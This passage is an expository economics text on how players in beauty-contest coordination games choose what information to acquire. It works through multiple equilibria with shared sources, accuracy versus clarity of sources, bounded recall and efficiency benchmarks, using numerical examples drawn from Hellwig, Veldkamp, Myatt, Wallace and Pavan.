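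We can see why by comparing the basic loss with the one Hellwig and colleagues use, which keeps only the squared distance from the target and drops the part that no single player can affect. Players have the same incentives under both losses, so their actions, the value of a private signal and the equilibrium precision of 3 are also the same.

If a player already holds precision 3 and everyone else goes from knowing nothing to holding precision 3 as well, the player's expected loss falls from about 0.31 to 0.20 under the basic loss. Under the squared distance from the target, it rises from about 0.06 to 0.16. The others' learning raises the value of the player's own signal from 0.1875 to 0.48 in both cases, even though it harms the player in the second.

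With the basic loss, other players' learning stops helping the player exactly at the equilibrium, where everyone holds precision 3. A small further improvement in the others' signals still makes the player want to learn more, but its direct effect on the player's expected loss is zero.

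## Shared sources of information and multiple equilibria

In the models so far, players buy private signals, but much of what people know comes from sources that others can use too, such as newspapers, official statistics and company reports. Hellwig and Veldkamp show that when actions are complements, shared sources can create a range of equilibria.

### The newspaper example

Suppose every player gets the same newspaper and chooses how many pages to read. Each page is a small signal about the state, with the same error for everyone who reads it. A page is public information only if others read it. If one player reads page 10 and everyone else stops at page 9, page 10 is private information.

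Let r = 0.5, and suppose players know nothing beyond the prior and the newspaper. If everyone reads a page that raises the estimate of the state by 1, everyone's action also rises by 1. A player who skips the page then underestimates both the state and the average action by 1, and so misses the target by 1. If only one player reads the page, the average action does not change, and the reader's target rises by only 1 − r = 0.5. Because losses are quadratic, reading the page is worth four times as much when the others read it.

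Let p be the total precision of the pages everyone reads. Under the basic loss, the last of these pages is worth 1/(q + p)² per unit of precision, and the next page, which nobody else reads, is worth (1 − r)²/(q + p)². The marginal value of information therefore drops at the amount others have read. With q = 1 and p = 2, it drops from 0.11 to 0.03. If precision costs 0.04 per unit, nobody wants to read one page fewer or one page more. The same is true at p = 3, where the value drops from 0.06 to 0.02, so both amounts are equilibria.

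### Proposition 2

Hellwig and Veldkamp's Proposition 2 also covers signals whose errors are only partly shared, for instance because readers misunderstand a page in different ways. Let ρ be the correlation between two readers' errors on the same page: 1 if the errors are fully shared and 0 if they are private. The prior has precision 1, the cost C is convex, and the loss is in Hellwig and Veldkamp's units, which divide it by (1 − r)². In the limit of very small signals, everyone reading a total precision of p is an equilibrium if and only if

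(1 − rρ)² / (1 − rρ + (1 − r)p)² ≤ C′(p) ≤ 1 / (1 − rρ + (1 − r)p)².

The left side is the value of the next signal, which nobody else observes. The right side is the value of the last signal that everyone observes.

In these units the running example's cost is 0.16. With r = 0.5 and fully shared signals, the condition becomes

1/(1 + p)² ≤ 0.16 ≤ 4/(1 + p)².

The left inequality holds when p is at least 1.5, and the right one holds when p is at most 4, so any precision from 1.5 to 4 is an equilibrium. With private signals, both bounds equal 3, so the only equilibrium is 3.

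The end points of the newspaper's range also appeared in the game with private signals, where a player's best choice was 1.5 if the others learned nothing and 4 if they knew the state perfectly. With the newspaper, the lower end point applies when nobody else's action responds to the page a player is considering, and the upper one applies when everyone else responds fully to it.

Equilibria can differ in which pages players read, as well as in how many. Suppose everyone reads either the business pages or the political pages, and the two are equally informative. The average action then moves with the errors in whichever pages they choose. With private signals, players are also indifferent between equally precise sources, but their choice does not affect the average action because private errors cancel.

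### Why a little private noise does not help

In some coordination games, a little noise in players' private signals leaves only one equilibrium. Morris and Shin showed this in 1998 for currency attacks. Speculators who see slightly different signals about the economy can't be sure what others believe, and this uncertainty rules out all but one equilibrium.

Private noise does not have this effect on how much players choose to read, because players may disagree about the state but still agree about the variances and covariances that determine the value of reading another page. Adding private errors to the newspaper narrows the range of equilibria only gradually, as the table shows for the running example.

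| Correlation between readers' errors | Lowest equilibrium precision | Highest equilibrium precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 4.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.65 | 3.90 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 3.50 |
| 0.1 | 2.85 | 3.10 |
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Hellwig and Veldkamp regard a small correlation as harmless in practice because the equilibria are then almost identical, but a high correlation barely reduces the problem of multiple equilibria.

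Giving players private signals before they open the newspaper does not restore uniqueness either. In Hellwig and Veldkamp's slides, which use the basic loss, such a signal with precision t lowers both ends of the range by (1 − r)t, so the range stays just as wide. If t = 1, it moves from 1.5–4 to 1–3.5. Hellwig and Veldkamp suggest that disagreement about the variances could restore uniqueness, but they add that people who observe economic data continuously can usually work those variances out.

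### Why substitutes rule out a common choice

When r is negative, the marginal value of information jumps up once a player has read as much as the others. With r = −1, a page that everyone reads moves a player's target by 1, while a page that only one player reads moves it by 2, because the others' actions do not offset it. At a cost of 0.04 per unit, players are willing to keep reading the last shared page only if the precision p is at most 4, and to stop there only if p is at least 9. No p meets both conditions, so there is no equilibrium in which everyone reads the same pages, unless the cost is so high that nobody reads.

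Players instead look for pages that others have skipped. If the newspaper has far more pages than anyone wants to read, each player can read a different selection, and the pages act as private signals. Players then acquire a precision of 4.5, as they do with private signals at r = −1. Hellwig and Veldkamp see the same force in a model by Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh and Veldkamp, in which initially identical investors learn about different assets and so hold different portfolios.

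### Five ways to model learning

Hellwig and colleagues compare five common ways of modelling what people choose to learn. The table gives the number of equilibria when actions are complements. The last four rows apply when costs are convex.

| What players choose | Equilibria | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to learn the state exactly | Several at intermediate costs | Learning is a single large step, and it is worth more when others take it |
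| The precision of a private signal | One | Players respond too weakly to each other's learning |
| How many shared signals to buy | A range | The value of a signal drops at the amount others buy |
| How much attention to pay to a shared source | One | More attention reduces only the reader's own error |
| How accurate a version of a shared source to use | One symmetric equilibrium | The value of accuracy changes smoothly |

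The assumption that learning is all-or-nothing fits facts that are easy to look up, such as a bank balance or an election result. Learning the state is worth (1 − r)²/q if nobody else learns it and 1/q if everyone else does. At any cost between these two values, there is an equilibrium in which everyone learns the state and another in which nobody does. With r = 0.5 and q = 1, this happens at costs between 0.25 and 1.

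There is also an equilibrium in between, where some players learn the state and the rest do not. At a cost of 0.36, players are indifferent about learning if exactly a third of them are informed. This equilibrium is fragile, because everyone would want to learn if slightly more players did. The formula in the technical appendix by Hellwig and colleagues implies that a higher cost raises the share of informed players in this equilibrium, since more players must already be informed to make learning worthwhile.

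Purchased public signals fit a market for news, where a seller pays once to discover a fact and can then sell identical copies cheaply. Every buyer's copy therefore contains the same error. Unlike in the all-or-nothing case, the range of equilibria remains however finely the seller divides the news.

The sources in the last two rows have two kinds of error. Source noise is in the source itself and is common to all who consult it. Reading noise is each reader's own error. Myatt and Wallace (2012), in *Endogenous Information Acquisition in Coordination Games*, let players reduce their reading noise by giving a source more attention, and find a unique linear equilibrium. Although the source is shared, a player who reads it slightly more carefully does not acquire news that the others lack. The value of extra attention therefore does not drop suddenly at the level that others choose.

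In the remaining case, players choose between outlets that carry the same news with different amounts of source noise. Hellwig and colleagues call this a choice of clarity, but Myatt and Wallace would call it a choice of accuracy, because they use "clarity" to mean low reading noise. All the outlets share one underlying error, which the less accurate ones magnify. A player who switches to a slightly more accurate outlet still makes almost the same error as everyone else, so the switch mainly improves the player's estimate of the state and has almost no effect on coordination.

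Suppose there is no reading noise and everyone uses an outlet of precision p. The marginal value of precision is (1 − r)/(q + p)² for both a small increase and a small decrease, so it does not drop suddenly at p. This value lies between the two in the newspaper example. In the running example, the only symmetric equilibrium is a precision of about 2.5, whereas with the newspaper any precision from 1.5 to 4 was an equilibrium.

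Learning the state more accurately can even hurt a player. Suppose r = 0.8, q = 1, and everyone else uses an outlet of precision 3. A player who also uses that outlet has an expected loss of 0.01 from missing the target. A player who learns the state exactly, but not what the others' outlet reported, has an expected loss of 0.12. Reading more pages of a newspaper can't hurt a player in this way, because the player still knows what was on the pages that everyone has read.

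This way of modelling learning only makes sense if each player uses a single outlet. Without reading noise, a player who compared two outlets of different accuracy could work out both the state and the common error exactly.

### Costs that fall with precision

A mutual-information cost can bring back multiple equilibria even with private signals, because each extra unit of precision costs less than the one before. Hellwig and colleagues compare this to a search that becomes more refined. One yes-or-no question can narrow the state to half of a range, and a second can narrow it to a quarter. If all values in the range are equally likely, each answer halves the standard deviation and so quadruples precision, but every answer costs the same.

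At an information price of λ, a little more precision costs λ/(2(q + t)) per unit. Setting this equal to the marginal value, (1 − r + rw)²/(q + t)², gives a player's best choice:

q + t = 2(1 − r + rw)²/λ,

or t = 0 if the right side is below q. With a constant cost c per unit, the corresponding formula was q + t = (1 − r + rw)/√c. Players have a single best choice under either cost, but the mutual-information cost makes them respond more strongly to what others know. Others' learning affects the choice through w, and the term containing w is now squared.

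As a result, the slope of the best response at an equilibrium with positive learning doubles from r(1 − w) to 2r(1 − w). Multiple equilibria require a slope of at least 1 somewhere. Since w is between 0 and 1, this is possible only if r is above 1/2.

To find the information prices that produce several equilibria, substitute the equilibrium value of w and solve for λ:

λ = 2(1 − r)²(q + t) / (q + (1 − r)t)².

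At this price, it is an equilibrium for everyone to buy precision t. If r is 1/2 or less, the right side falls as t rises, so each price has at most one equilibrium with positive learning. If r is above 1/2, the right side starts at 2(1 − r)²/q, rises to a peak of (1 − r)/(2rq) and then falls. Any price between the starting value and the peak therefore gives two equilibria with positive learning and a third in which nobody learns.

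With r = 0.75 and q = 1, there are multiple equilibria when the price λ is between 0.125 and 0.167. At λ = 4/27, or about 0.148, everyone buys a precision of 0 in one equilibrium, 0.5 in another and 5 in a third.

| Precision the others hold | Their weight w | Best choice of precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 5 |

The middle equilibrium is fragile. If the others hold slightly more than 0.5, a player wants more than the others have, and repeated responses lead towards 5. If they hold slightly less, repeated responses lead towards 0.

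Ui (2022), in *Impacts of Public Information on Flexible Information Acquisition*, finds the equilibria of this game for every level of common precision. Ui notes that Tommaso Denti had earlier guaranteed uniqueness by assuming, in the notation used here, that q is below 2(1 − r)²/λ. In the example that limit is 0.84, so the assumption fails at q = 1.

The shape of the cost also matters for shared sources. In *Attention Misallocation, Social Welfare and Policy Implications*, Chen, Luo and Pei (2015) give players a fixed amount of attention, measured by the fall in entropy, to divide between a private source and a public one. Players may all attend only to the private source, only to the public one, or to both. All three can be equilibria if the sources are of similar quality, attention is scarce, and either the wish to coordinate or the correlation between the sources is strong enough. Chen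 and colleagues attribute the difference from Myatt and Wallace's result to entropy not being a convex function of precision.

### What the assumption of private signals requires

Private signals make models much easier to use. In *Optimal and Myopic Information Acquisition* (2017), players learn over many periods with limited capacity in each. If their signals are independent given the state, players follow a fixed sequence of learning in every equilibrium. But Hellwig and Veldkamp warn that independence needs a good justification, because it is a stringent assumption and determines a model's predictions.

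The assumption that people learn independently is easiest to defend when they do their own research, as in Hellwig and Veldkamp's example of market analysts with separate research departments. It is harder to defend if the departments all start from the same official statistics. Independence also fails when firms choose when to update and learn all past shocks each time they do, because firms that update on the same date learn the same things.

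A modeller also has to explain why players who want to coordinate don't choose the same sources. *Information Choice and Diversity* (Gendron-Saulnier and Gordon, 2015) holds the quality of information fixed and lets players choose only how closely their signals depend on other players' signals. If players want higher actions both when the state is higher and when others' actions are higher, there is an equilibrium in which they all choose the same public information, provided it is available. If actions are substitutes but the state matters enough, there is an equilibrium in which information is as private as possible. Private signals are therefore a natural assumption for substitutes, but with complements players may prefer to share a source.

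One way to prevent this is to not let players choose their sources. In *Public Communication and Information Acquisition*, each person sees a random selection of the available public signals. This assumption is plausible when people come across news by chance, but less so when everyone can choose to read the same front page.

Hellwig and Veldkamp's preferred defence is rational inattention: everyone may have access to the same facts, but people make their own errors when they absorb them. *Unrestricted information acquisition* (2023) points out that most earlier models assume that players acquire information independently. Ui's model instead lets players learn about one another's signals as well as the state, and the set of equilibria is the same as when they can learn only about the state.

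This defence supports independent errors, but the mutual-information cost that usually comes with it is not convex. A modeller who relies on the defence for a unique equilibrium must therefore also justify either r ≤ 1/2 or an information price outside the range that produces three equilibria. At q = 1 and r = 0.85, the value common in new Keynesian models, that range is 0.045 to 0.088.

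## Dividing attention among sources that differ in accuracy and clarity

If people make their own errors when they absorb shared facts, most information is neither fully public nor fully private. Everyone can read a central bank's statement, for example, but two readers may interpret it differently. Myatt and Wallace (2008), in *On the Sources and Value of Information*, point out that a model with only public and private signals cannot describe a bank that starts to speak less clearly, because its statement then becomes partly private. Such models also conflate two kinds of improvement, since a more precise public signal has less noise at the source (source noise), while a more precise private signal has less noise in how people read it (reading noise).

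In Myatt and Wallace's 2012 article on costly attention, players choose the sources that are easiest to understand, even when those sources are inaccurate.

### Sources that are public to a degree

Everyone who reads a source gets the same source noise, which has variance k, so a low k means an accurate source. A player who gives the source attention z (z no longer stands for the common estimate) adds reading noise of variance n²/z, where n measures how hard the source is to read and is low for a clear source.

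Suppose there are three sources of news about the economy. A headline is clear (k = 4) but inaccurate (n = 0.5). A magazine article is in between, with n = 1 and k = 1. A technical paper is accurate (n = 2) but hard to read (k = 0.25). Reducing the variance of reading noise to 1 takes a quarter of a unit of attention for the headline, one unit for the article and four for the paper.

If all players give a source attention z, the correlation between two readers' total errors is

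k / (k + n²/z).

Myatt and Wallace call this correlation the source's publicity. It is 0 for a source with no source noise and 1 for a source with no reading noise. Otherwise, it rises with the attention people pay. If everyone gives the article one unit of attention, its publicity is 0.5, and with three units it is 0.75. No single player can make a source public. If the others give the article one unit each, the errors of a player who reads it perfectly still correlate with theirs at only 0.71, because the others still misread it.

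### Solving for attention

Suppose each unit of attention costs c and players have a flat prior, meaning they know nothing about the state before they read. A player's action is then a weighted average of what they have read, with weights that add up to 1.

As in the basic game, players use their information as a team would if it wanted to minimise dispersion plus (1 − r) times nonfundamental volatility. A source with weight w adds n²w²/z to dispersion and kw² to volatility. Once attention has a cost, the team minimises the sum, over all sources, of

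(1 − r)kw² + n²w²/z + cz.

For any given weight, the best amount of attention is z = wn/√c. The second and third terms then both equal wn√c, so each source contributes

(1 − r)kw² + 2n√c w.

The remaining choice is how to divide the weight. If moving a little weight from one source to another would lower the total, the division cannot be the best one. The marginal cost of weight must therefore be the same for every source in use. Half of that marginal cost is (1 − r)kw + n√c. Let λ now stand for its common value, in place of the price of information. Then

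w = (λ − n√c) / ((1 − r)k)

if n√c is below λ, and w = 0 otherwise. The value of λ is whatever makes the weights add up to 1.

The game with private signals is a special case. A shared prior of precision q is like a source that everybody has already read perfectly, with n = 0 and k = 1/q. A private signal has no source noise (k = 0), and setting n = 1 makes its precision equal to the attention it gets. Players use such a source only if λ = n√c, which here is √c. The prior then gets weight q√c/(1 − r), and the private signal gets the rest. Attention to the private signal is 1/√c − q/(1 − r), as before.

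### An example with three sources

At c = 0.04, the values of n√c for the headline, the article and the paper are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. When r = 0, λ is about 0.54, so players read all three. The paper gets the most weight because it is so accurate.

| Coordination weight r | Weight on headline | Weight on article | Weight on paper | Total attention | Dispersion | Nonfundamental volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
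| −1 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.66 | 8.1 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 7.5 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 6.3 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 4.0 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| 0.98 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.10 | 4.00 |

Players stop reading the paper when r reaches 0.725 and the article when r reaches 0.975. Above 0.975, everyone follows the headline alone. Their actions are very close together, but the average action misses the state by as much as the headline does, with an error variance of 4, compared with 0.25 for the unread paper.

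### Why clarity decides which sources players read

Whether players read a source depends on its n and on λ. The source's own accuracy affects only how much weight they give it if they read it. At r = 0.9, where λ is 0.26, players would start reading the technical paper if it were rewritten so that n fell from 2 to below 1.3, but they would still ignore it if it became perfectly accurate and n stayed at 2.

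This is because source noise hardly matters when a source has very little weight. It adds kw² to the variance, which is only 0.0001k at a weight of 0.01. Reading noise and the cost of attention together add 2n√c w, which shrinks only in proportion to the weight. So when a player considers giving a source a first small amount of weight, the only deterrent that matters is the difficulty of reading it.

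The accuracy of the clearer sources does matter, because it affects λ. If the headline were more accurate, players would have less to gain from reading anything else. They read the headline alone if

(1 − r) × 4 ≤ 0.2 − 0.1,

where 4 is the headline's k and the right side is the difference in n√c between the article and the headline. Cutting the headline's k to 1 would let this happen at r = 0.9 instead of 0.975.

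Players who want only to match the state, and not to coordinate, also rank sources by clarity. In the example, they would drop the technical paper if attention cost more than about 0.53 per unit. A wish to coordinate makes players more selective. The equilibrium weights depend on c and r only through √c/(1 − r), so at r = 0.9 players weight the sources as a lone forecaster would if attention cost a hundred times as much.

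### What a stronger wish to coordinate does

Players consult several sources so that the errors average out. An error in a source that everybody uses moves a player's action away from the state but not away from other players' actions. A higher r therefore reduces the harm from shared errors but not the harm from a player's own misreadings, so players have less reason to add another source. In the formula, a higher r lowers λ, and the sources that are hardest to read drop out first.

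As r rises, what players learn also becomes more public. This always happens because the cost of players' attention equals the remaining dispersion in equilibrium, so the team minimises (1 − r) times volatility plus twice dispersion. A higher r puts less weight on volatility, so the team accepts more of it in return for less dispersion. The correlation between the errors in two players' actions rises from 0.44 at r = 0 to 0.86 at r = 0.9. Because dispersion falls, total attention falls too.

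Not every source becomes more public as r rises. Players shift attention from the technical paper to the article until r reaches 0.725, and then from the article to the headline. The article's publicity peaks at 0.78 and falls back to 0.75 at r = 0.9.

Players drop the paper even when their total attention is fixed. Suppose they have exactly four units to divide. At r = 0 they give about 2.5 units to the paper, 1.3 to the article and 0.2 to the headline. At r = 0.9 they give three to the article, one to the headline and none to the paper.

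Experimenters have since tested whether people neglect accurate sources that are hard to read. *Information acquisition and use by networked players* (Myatt and Wallace, 2019) extends the model to players who care more about some people's actions than others'.

### Party leaders as sources

The distinction between accuracy and clarity first appeared in Dewan and Myatt's political model of party activists, where the sources are speeches by party leaders. A leader has a sense of direction, which is the ability to judge the best policy, and clarity of communication, which is the ability to make activists understand it.

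Dewan and Myatt find that a leader with perfect clarity has more influence than one with a perfect sense of direction. When attention is fixed, a source's weight is proportional to

1 / ((1 − r)k + n²/z).

Suppose one leader is perfectly clear but misjudges the policy with an error of variance 1, while another has perfect judgment but leaves each listener with an error of variance 1. An activist would learn as much about the policy from either speech alone, but at r = 0.5 the clear leader has twice the influence, because activists who follow that leader all make the same mistake.

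When activists choose how much attention to pay, only the leader who speaks most clearly can monopolise the agenda. Clarity is not sufficient, because, as with the headline, activists have a reason to listen to someone else if the leader's judgment is poor enough.

Dewan and Myatt also find that leaders sometimes attract more attention by being obscure. In the example with r = 0, players give the headline 0.27 units of attention, but they would give it 0.43 if it were as hard to read as the article. Its weight in their actions would still fall, from 0.11 to 0.09. A very clear source takes little attention to understand and a very unclear one isn't worth the effort, so people tend to spend the most time on sources in between.

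### When the equilibrium is unique

As long as every source has some source noise, the team's objective is strictly convex in weights and attention together. The team's problem therefore has only one solution, and there is only one linear equilibrium. Players cannot split into groups that read different sources, because they all face the same average behaviour and have a single best response to it.

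Nonlinear rules need a separate argument. The earlier proof assumed that actions have finite variance and averaged over all possible states, which is impossible with a flat prior. Myatt and Wallace consider rules that stay within some fixed distance of a linear rule, and report that the linear equilibrium is the only one among these.

The cost of attention does not have to be linear. Hellwig and colleagues credit the 2012 article with proving that the equilibrium is unique with two sources when the cost depends on the total precision with which players read. *Attention, Coordination, and Bounded Recall* (Pavan 2014, published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2025) proves that there is only one symmetric equilibrium for any smooth, convex cost, even if some sources cost more to read than others. Each source's clarity then matters relative to its cost. If attention to the headline cost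 0.64 per unit, the headline's n√c would be 0.4, and players would be no quicker to read it than the technical paper.

The equilibrium may not be unique when costs are not convex. Suppose r = 0.9 and there are two headlines, each with n = 0.5 and k = 4. If attention is the only cost, everyone gives the headlines equal weight. Now add a fee of 0.1 for opening each one. If everyone else reads only the first headline, opening the second reduces a player's expected loss by 0.02, which is less than the fee, so nobody opens it. If everyone else reads both, a player who skips one loses 2, so everybody opens both. The game therefore has three symmetric equilibria, in which everyone reads only the first headline, only the second, or both.

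Myatt and Wallace also study a mutual-information cost. Pavan notes that the equilibrium may then no longer be unique when the wish to coordinate is strong enough, which is also true with private signals.

### Other payoffs

The ranking by clarity also holds for payoffs other than the basic loss. Pavan allows any quadratic payoff with r below 1, including those in which other people's actions directly help or harm a player. These direct effects change whether the equilibrium is good for the group, but not how players divide their attention.

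Apart from r, two features of the payoff affect attention. One is how quickly a player's payoff falls as their action moves away from the best one. The other is how much players would change their actions when the state rises by 1, if they all knew the state. If they would change them by 2 instead of 1, a mistake about the state lowers a player's payoff four times as much, and players behave as if attention itself reduced their payoff by only a quarter as much. In the example they would read more, but at r = 0.9 they would still ignore the technical paper.

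Pavan's players also share a prior, so as r approaches 1 they can coordinate on it and read nothing. Players with a flat prior must learn from something, so they always read the clearest source. If players in the example had a prior of precision 1, they would read nothing once r reached 0.9.

### Players who forget where their opinions came from

In the models so far, players remember what each source said, so they can decide how much weight to give it when they act. Pavan doubts that people can do this when they have many sources. An investor who has read dozens of articles about a possible collapse of the euro may have a sensible estimate of its likelihood but no idea how much any one article contributed to the estimate.

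Pavan models this as bounded recall, in which players update their beliefs correctly but remember only their overall belief about the state when they act. This forgetting matters in a game because knowing where a belief came from helps a player guess whether others share it. It would not matter to someone who only wanted to match the state, because the overall belief contains everything relevant to that goal.

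At r = 0.9, players with perfect recall give one unit of attention to the headline and three to the article. A pure forecaster who had read them that carefully would give the headline a weight of 0.24. The players give it 0.40, because the headline is a better guide to what others will do. Players with bounded recall can't make this adjustment, because the two sources have already merged into a single estimate in which the headline has the forecaster's weight. With a flat prior, they can do no better than act on that estimate.

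Players can still adjust how much they read. In the new equilibrium, attention to the headline falls from 1 to 0.6, and attention to the article rises from 3 to 3.8. Pavan finds that bounded recall generally shifts attention away from the most and least public sources towards those in between. A very public source may be inaccurate, and players can no longer separate its error from the rest of what they know. A very private source adds a player's own misreadings, and the player can no longer reduce their effect on actions by giving the source less weight. Sources in between are reasonably informative about both the state and other players.

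The range in between can be wide. At r = 0.5 and the attention levels that players choose with perfect recall, it runs from a publicity of about 0.05 to 0.65, which includes the technical paper (0.18) but not the article (0.71).

With bounded recall, free information can also make a player worse off. In the equilibrium at r = 0.9, a player's expected loss before the cost of attention is 0.26. If one player could read the technical paper perfectly at no cost, that player's estimate of the state would be much more accurate but further from everyone else's, and the expected loss would rise to 0.63. A player with perfect recall could avoid this increase by ignoring the paper.

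When the cost depends only on total attention, a source can gain attention from bounded recall only if its clarity is in a middle range, and a source in that range that loses attention must lose all of it. But Pavan could not rule out an equilibrium in which players read one source and ignore a clearer one, so clarity alone may no longer decide which sources they read.

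## When private learning is too much or too little for the group

In the running example, each player acquires a private signal of precision 3. To judge whether this is too much, we compare it with what the players would choose if they could agree in advance on how much to learn and how to use what they learn. That choice depends partly on features of their payoffs that don't affect how they behave when each chooses alone.

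### A planner who cannot pool signals

The usual benchmark is a planner who minimises the players' average loss, including the cost of learning. The planner chooses how much precision each player buys and the rule that turns signals into actions, but cannot pass one player's signal to another. Angeletos and Pavan, who propose this benchmark for games with fixed information, compare the planner to someone who sends each player a supervisor. The supervisors control how the players use their information but cannot talk to each other.

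A planner who could pool the players' signals would learn the state exactly, however little each player had learned, because private errors cancel in a large group. The planner could then tell everyone to match the state. Any equilibrium would look bad by comparison, just because the players' information is dispersed. A planner who cannot pool signals faces the same dispersed information as the players, so any gap between the planner's choices and theirs comes from their incentives.

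### Testing for efficient use

Private errors cause dispersion, and the error in the common estimate causes nonfundamental volatility. If players would all choose the right action when they knew the state, we can write the group's average loss, before the cost of learning, as

A × dispersion + B × nonfundamental volatility.

The planner's choice of w, the weight on the private signal, depends only on the ratio B/A. We saw earlier that a team with A = 1 and B = 1 − r would choose the same w as the players do in equilibrium. The planner therefore wants players to act as if their coordination weight were

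r* = 1 − B/A.

Angeletos and Pavan call r* the socially optimal degree of coordination. If r equals r*, players use their information efficiently. They give the common estimate too much weight if r is above r* and too little if r is below it.

A strong reaction to public news therefore doesn't prove inefficiency. Angeletos and Pavan discuss firms that respond heavily to shared information because their investments make one another more productive. This response makes total investment volatile, but the group would benefit if the firms coordinated even more. The same is true in many new Keynesian models, where differences between firms' prices are wasteful in themselves, which raises A.

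### Testing for efficient acquisition

A player's private error adds w²/t to the variance of the player's action around the average. If the player buys slightly more precision and leaves w unchanged, this variance falls by w²/t² per unit. The player will also want to adjust w, but w was already the best choice, so a small adjustment has almost no effect on the loss (the envelope argument). An extra unit of precision is therefore worth w²/t² to the player. In the running example that is 0.36/9 = 0.04, which equals the cost.

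The same argument applies to the planner, who also starts from the best w. An extra unit of precision for everyone reduces dispersion by w²/t², and each unit of dispersion lowers the group's payoff by A, so the extra precision is worth A × w²/t² to the group. If players use their information efficiently, their w is the same as the planner's, and the private and group values of precision differ only by the factor A.

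*Information Acquisition and Welfare*, the 2014 paper by Colombo, Femminis and Pavan, gives a test for whether players learn too much or too little. When players use information efficiently, they also acquire the efficient amount if dispersion has no external effect, which here means that A = 1. A player who acquires a better signal counts the improvement in their own action but ignores how the lower dispersion affects others. If dispersion harms others, players learn too little, and if it benefits others, they learn too much.

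Players who use information efficiently may therefore still acquire an inefficient amount of it. Suppose that in the running example half of each player's loss goes to the other players, in equal shares. The group then bears only half of the original losses, so A and B are both half as large and r* is still 0.5. Players use their signals as the planner would like, but the planner would have them acquire a precision of only 1.54, because half of each player's gain from learning comes at the expense of others. In *Efficiency with Endogenous Information Choice*, Venkateswaran and Llosa (2012) trace inefficient learning in a beauty contest to this kind of difference in scale between the group's losses and the individual's.

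Szkup's slides give a formula for the efficient precision. With a constant cost c per unit, it becomes

t = R√(A/c) − q/(1 − r*),

or zero if this is negative. R is the amount by which the group would want actions to rise when the state rises by 1, if everyone knew the state. The players' own choice follows the same formula with A = 1, R = 1 and r in place of r*.

Learning can therefore be inefficient for two other reasons, even when A = 1. First, r may differ from r*. Players who coordinate too much put too little weight on their private signals and so have too little reason to improve them, while those who coordinate too little learn too much. Second, players may respond too weakly to the state even when they know it, as firms may do when they ignore how their investment benefits others. If R were 1.2 in the running example and nothing else changed, the efficient precision would be 4 instead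 of 3.

### Three payoffs with the same behaviour

We can now compare three versions of the game. Version (a) has the basic loss,

(1 − r)(a − θ)² + r(a − ā)².

Version (b) is Morris and Shin's. A player's average squared distance from the other actions is (a − ā)² plus dispersion, and the population average of that distance, which Morris and Shin subtract, is twice dispersion. The loss is therefore the basic loss minus r × dispersion. Version (c) is the squared distance from the target,

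(a − rā − (1 − r)θ)².

The three losses differ only in terms that no single player can affect, so players use the same weight of 0.6 and buy the same precision of 3 in all three cases. An economist who observed every purchase and every action could not tell which loss the players faced.

The group's interests do differ. A player's distance from the state is their distance from the average action plus the average action's distance from the state. Averaging the basic loss over players therefore gives

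dispersion + (1 − r) × volatility.

The players' choices minimise exactly this, so r* = r and A = 1. Players pass both tests, and the efficient precision is 3. Hébert and La'O (2020), in *Information Acquisition, Efficiency, and Non-Fundamental Volatility*, study efficiency for a much wider class of information costs.

In version (b), subtracting r × dispersion leaves

(1 − r) × (dispersion + volatility).

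The benefits of coordination cancel out across the group, because one player can gain only at the others' expense. The group cares only about how close actions are to the state, so r* = 0 and the planner wants players to use the Bayesian weight, t/(q + t). The average loss is then (1 − r)/(q + t), and an extra unit of precision reduces it by (1 − r)/(q + t)². Setting this equal to c gives

t = √((1 − r)/c) − q,

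which is √12.5 − 1, or about 2.54.

In version (c), a player's distance from the target is their distance from the average action plus 1 − r times the average action's distance from the state. The average loss is

dispersion + (1 − r)² × volatility,

so A = 1 and r* = 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The efficient precision is 5 − 1/0.25 = 1.

| | (a) Basic loss | (b) Zero-sum coordination | (c) Distance from target |
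|---|---|---|---|
| Group's weight on dispersion, A | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Group's weight on volatility, B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Socially optimal coordination weight, r* | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Equilibrium precision | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Efficient precision | 3 | 2.54 | 1 |
| Average loss in equilibrium, with learning costs | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Average loss under the planner, with learning costs | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

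In version (c), players would be better off if nobody learned anything. They would choose the common estimate and lose 0.25 each, compared with 0.28 in equilibrium. But if the others learned nothing, any one player could gain 0.09 by acquiring a signal of precision 1.5. When everyone acquires signals, everyone's target becomes harder to match. In version (a), players also benefit directly when the average action is closer to the state, which offsets this effect at the equilibrium.

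### When a zero-sum contest produces too little learning

Players in version (b) can learn too little as well as too much, even though they are partly competing for a fixed prize. If precision costs 0.16 per unit instead of 0.04, the equilibrium precision is 1/0.4 − 2 = 0.5, which is below the efficient precision of √(0.5/0.16) − 1, or about 0.77.

This happens because version (b) has two opposing distortions. Dispersion benefits others, which leads players to learn too much. But players also coordinate too much, so they put too little weight on their private signals and learn too little. The first distortion is larger when information is easy to acquire and players already rely heavily on their signals, while the second is larger when information is hard to acquire and they barely use them.

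With q = 1 and r = 0.5, the two distortions cancel at a cost of about 0.086, where both the players and the planner choose a precision of 1.41. At costs between 0.25 and 0.5, no player learns anything in equilibrium, although the planner would have every player acquire some information.

### A planner who controls only learning

So far the planner has controlled both learning and the use of signals. A government might be able to influence how much research firms do but not how they use the results. It then has to choose t knowing that players will use their signals as they do in equilibrium.

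In version (a) this makes no difference, since players already use their signals efficiently. In version (b), the best precision rises from 2.54 to about 2.79, because players rely too little on their private signals and rely on them more when they are more precise. A planner who could dictate the weight players put on their signals would not need to raise precision to correct this.

Llosa and Venkateswaran (2013), in slides with the same title as their 2012 paper, give a formula that separates the two effects. In version (b), the value of a little more precision to the group, as a multiple of its value to the player, is

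(1 − r) + 2(1 − w/w*),

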